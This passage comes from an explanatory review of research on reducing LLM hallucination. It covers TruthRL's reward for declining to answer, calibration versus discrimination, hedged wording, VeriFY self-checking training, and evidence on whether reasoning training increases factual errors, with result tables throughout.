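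| 1 right, 1 declined, 2 wrong | Three-valued | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| | Right-or-wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 declined, 3 wrong | Three-valued | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| | Right-or-wrong | – | 0 | 0 |

When the model can usually answer a question, both rewards discourage declining. When it gets every attempt wrong, it learns nothing from the right-or-wrong reward, while the three-valued reward makes declining more likely. Wei and colleagues say the three-valued reward penalises declining in any group with at least one right answer, but under their formula it does so only when right answers outnumber wrong ones, as the second group shows. TruthRL therefore teaches the model to answer when its chance of being right is above one half, which is Kalai and colleagues' threshold when a wrong answer loses one point.

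Because the model keeps writing new responses, the reward reflects what it can answer at each stage of training. The researchers also tried a fixed list of unknown questions, which the original model had got wrong in all 256 attempts, and gave a reward of +1 for declining them. This lowered the average net score from 25.6 to 23.2.

The method depends heavily on the quality of the grader. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model as the grader, the trained model declined to answer about 96% of the questions and got none right. This was probably because the program rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, which made declining the safest response.

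### How many right answers TruthRL lost

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Two of the other sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, require the model to combine several facts. The table shows averages over the four tests. "Refusal tuning" means SFT with "I don't know" as the target for questions on the fixed list, and "retrieval" means the prompt included documents from a search.

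| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| | Ordinary SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| | Refusal tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| | Refusal tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
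| | Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieval | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| | Refusal tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 45% |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

Without retrieval, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% and reduced its right answers by only 1.1 percentage points. The right-or-wrong version is a fairer comparison, because its training differed only in the reward. Compared with that version, TruthRL produced 16% fewer right answers with Llama and 35% fewer with Qwen, but less than a third as many wrong answers with either model.

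Refusal tuning worked much worse on Llama. It made the model decline nearly half of the questions, but the share of right answers among its attempts hardly changed, so its refusals were no better targeted than random ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training data, the refusal-tuned model declined 91%, although the original model had solved 83%. The TruthRL model declined under 3% and solved slightly more than the original.

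TruthRL was most useful on questions that almost no method could answer. On a set of these from CRAG, the TruthRL model declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the version trained with a right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong.

Developers can make the model more or less cautious by changing r, the reward for declining to answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The table gives results for Llama on CRAG with retrieval. The last column applies a three-point penalty for wrong answers, which corresponds to a 75% threshold.

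| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Score with a three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for declining, partly because they use the net score, which has a built-in 50% threshold. The more cautious model would be better for medical advice, where mistakes do more harm.

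TruthRL made less difference to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. It reduced wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0%, while right answers stayed at about 51%. GPT-5 gave more wrong answers (28.3%) than the trained Llama model, but had a better net score because it answered 65.1% of the questions correctly.

### Calibration and discrimination

The GPT-5 comparison supports Yona and colleagues' argument that models have become more reliable mainly by learning more facts, as WikiExpert did. These researchers doubt that training can make a model much better at recognising which of its answers are wrong.

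Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the share of right answers: for example, 60% of the answers with a confidence of 0.6 are right. They discriminate well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no help in deciding which answers to withhold.

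AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 scored at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

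To estimate how many right answers would be lost by using such scores to withhold wrong ones, the researchers ran a simulation without a real model. They created 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, and drew a confidence score for each. The scores for right and wrong answers overlapped, and a correction made them almost perfectly calibrated. They then withheld the least confident answers until only 5% of all questions had a wrong answer. The table shows the results per 100 questions.

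| AUROC | Right answers withheld | Right answers left | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers withheld | 0% | 75 | 25 |
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 5 |
| 0.95 or higher | under 5% | over 71 | 5 |

Withholding answers at random until only 5 wrong ones remained would leave 15 right answers, so even a weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones helps. But no method they reviewed comes close to 0.95 on factual questions.

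The exact share of right answers lost depends on the shape of the simulated scores and on the 5% target. TruthRL did better than the simulation would suggest. Compared with the right-or-wrong version of Llama, the TruthRL version gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers and 16% fewer right ones. With the simulated scores behind the 0.71 row, the same cut in wrong answers would remove about 38% of the right ones. The comparison is rough because the two versions of Llama may answer the same question differently. It suggests that training can improve on typical confidence scores, although the loss of right answers remains considerable.

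Yona and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that models can recognise all their errors. Models repeat some false answers every time with high confidence, and probes that detect falsehoods on one kind of question often fail on another. Models trained to confess when they have deliberately broken a rule did not learn to report their hallucinations. The researchers accept that a model may contain better information about truth than current probes can read. Goodfire's probes give this view some support, although they missed many hallucinations.

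Yona and colleagues also plotted leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified. Most models answered nearly every question and made many errors, while those that made fewer errors often declined to answer and gave fewer right answers. No model answered most questions with few errors. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 come closer, but we can't tell from their scores whether they are better at recognising their errors or know more. The second explanation would fit the argument.

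### Hedging instead of declining

If a model can't reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it could still give the answers it is unsure of and mark them as uncertain. Suppose it has 100 answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. Declining all of them avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 right answers. Yona and colleagues would have the model give all 100 with a phrase such as "I think, but I'm not sure".

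The wording should reflect how consistent the model is. They measure its confidence in a claim by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many answers agree with the claim. They measure decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by its wording. For a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − | decisiveness − confidence |

Suppose a model names Marta Quill as the designer of the Orrin lighthouse in six out of ten attempts, so its confidence is 0.6. If it states her name without hedging and a reader would take the claim as 95% certain, the faithfulness is 0.65. If it writes "probably Marta Quill" and a reader would take that as 60% certain, the faithfulness is 1. A version of this measure averages over all confidence levels and gives 0.5 to a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. Leading models usually score between 0.5 and 0.7.

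This goal is easier to reach than perfect discrimination, because a model can match its wording to how consistent its answers are, whether or not they are true. Hedging therefore doesn't help with errors that the model repeats every time. It makes other false answers easier for the reader to notice, but doesn't reduce their number.

Training a model to hedge has the same weakness as refusal tuning. A training example that expresses uncertainty about a fact becomes wrong once the model has learned that fact, and the model may learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name, even when it knows the answer. Human feedback could also undo the training, since raters tend to trust assertive answers.

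### Training a model to check its own answer

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, try to improve discrimination itself. Their method, VeriFY, teaches a model to test each answer before giving it. The training examples come from this procedure:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A larger model writes a checking question, such as a rephrased or reversed version of the original.
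3. The model answers the checking question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the checking question and its answer in the prompt.
5. The larger model judges whether the first and second answers agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and if not, it ends with a refusal.

For example, the model might first answer that Marta Quill designed the Orrin lighthouse. The checking question is which lighthouse she designed, and the model names a different one. If the model then names someone else when it answers the original question again, the example ends with a refusal.

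The researchers discard examples in which the answers agree on something false, or disagree even though the first was right. They then fine-tune the model on the whole text so that it learns to write the checks itself, which makes each response longer. Some of the intermediate answers are false, so the researchers mask them, leaving them out of the loss to avoid teaching them to the model.

The next table gives results on TriviaQA for a version that masks everything up to the last false answer. Refusal training here means fine-tuning the model to decline questions it had answered wrongly.

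| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 79.9% | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| | Refusal training | 70.2% | 9.5% | 20.3% |
| | VeriFY | 75.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 67.1% | 32.2% | 0.8% |
| | Refusal training | 52.9% | 7.9% | 39.1% |
| | VeriFY | 61.1% | 10.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 76.8% | 23.1% | 0.1% |
| | Refusal training | 62.4% | 6.4% | 31.3% |
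| | VeriFY | 70.9% | 7.2% | 21.9% |

Yona and colleagues recommend comparing methods at the same error rate, because a method can reduce errors just by making the model decline to answer more often. VeriFY does well on this test. With Llama, it gives 5.6 points more right answers than refusal training at almost the same error rate. With Gemma, it gives 8.5 points more right answers and 0.8 points more errors.

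VeriFY still reduces coverage, with a loss in recall of 0.4% to 5.7% according to the abstract. On TriviaQA, however, the share of questions answered correctly fell by 1.1 to 6.0 percentage points across the eight models tested with the version in the table. In the worst case, the model lost about 9% of the right answers it had given before.

Altinisik and colleagues argue that training without masking reinforces false content. Their results only partly support this, since five of the eight models gave fewer wrong answers when trained without masking. Masking seems mainly to have made those five models decline to answer less often.

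The checks also worked on questions from other sources, but less well. On HotpotQA, Gemma 2 9B kept 82% of the right answers it had given before training, compared with 42% after refusal training. The share of right answers among its attempts rose only from 44% to 54%.

Models don't learn when to decline from examples written by a different family of models. After training on Qwen's examples, Gemma 2 9B declined only 1.5% of TriviaQA questions. Developers have to generate new data for each model, or at least each family, as with the rewritten answers of Becker and colleagues.

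### Does reasoning training raise hallucination?

VeriFY makes a model write more before it answers. Other developers train models to reason at length, mainly to solve mathematics and programming problems. Chen and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 suggested that this may increase factual errors. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) cites several studies in which long reasoning introduced unsupported claims or amplified early mistakes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also finds growing evidence of this, but reports that researchers disagree about whether it applies to models that have been through full post-training.

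The evidence that reasoning training causes the errors is weak. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 312 papers and company reports and looked for such evidence in 58 of them. None of the 58 established, under matched conditions, that a particular change both improved reasoning and made the model less reliable on facts. The DeepSeek comparison doesn't establish this either, because the two models also differ in other parts of their training.

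The choice of reward may matter more than the reasoning. In Wei and colleagues' experiment without retrieval, Llama never declined to answer after training with the right-or-wrong reward. Its right answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, but its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. The right-or-wrong rewards that developers commonly use for mathematics could also teach a model never to decline.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found no harm in a smaller experiment, reported in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with ordinary GRPO. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 54.4% to 73.4%, and its scores on three hallucination tests improved by 0.7 to 3.1 points. The training data included 2,000 factual questions as well as mathematics, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training either.

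Hu and colleagues also studied errors inside the reasoning of two other versions of Qwen3-4B. A larger model found the faulty step in each wrong solution and, if the step contained a factual error, rewrote the fact as a separate question. The small model answered nearly 70% of these questions correctly, so it had learned those facts but got them wrong in the middle of a long solution. Teaching the model more facts would not prevent such errors, and neither would training it to decline questions about facts it lacks.

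A reward for the final answer can also miss errors in the reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested small reasoning models on questions about a text they were given, so the errors it measured are intrinsic hallucinations. On news articles, 67.4% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 were faithful to the text, but only 6% of its chains of thought were faithful in every sentence. Many of the unfaithful sentences had little bearing on the answer, and when the researchers counted only the steps that mattered, 39% of the chains were fully faithful.

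Rewarding only the final answer made the hallucinations in the reasoning worse. Nie and colleagues therefore used a second model to check each sentence of the reasoning against the text, and rewarded the faithful ones. When the second model found an unfaithful sentence, the model in training also had to continue again from just before that sentence. Averaged over five question sets, this raised the share of faithful answers from 66.2% to 79.8% and the F1 score for correct answers from 44.9% to 62.3%. Rewarding only final answers brought faithfulness to 77.3% but reduced F1 to 38.7%.
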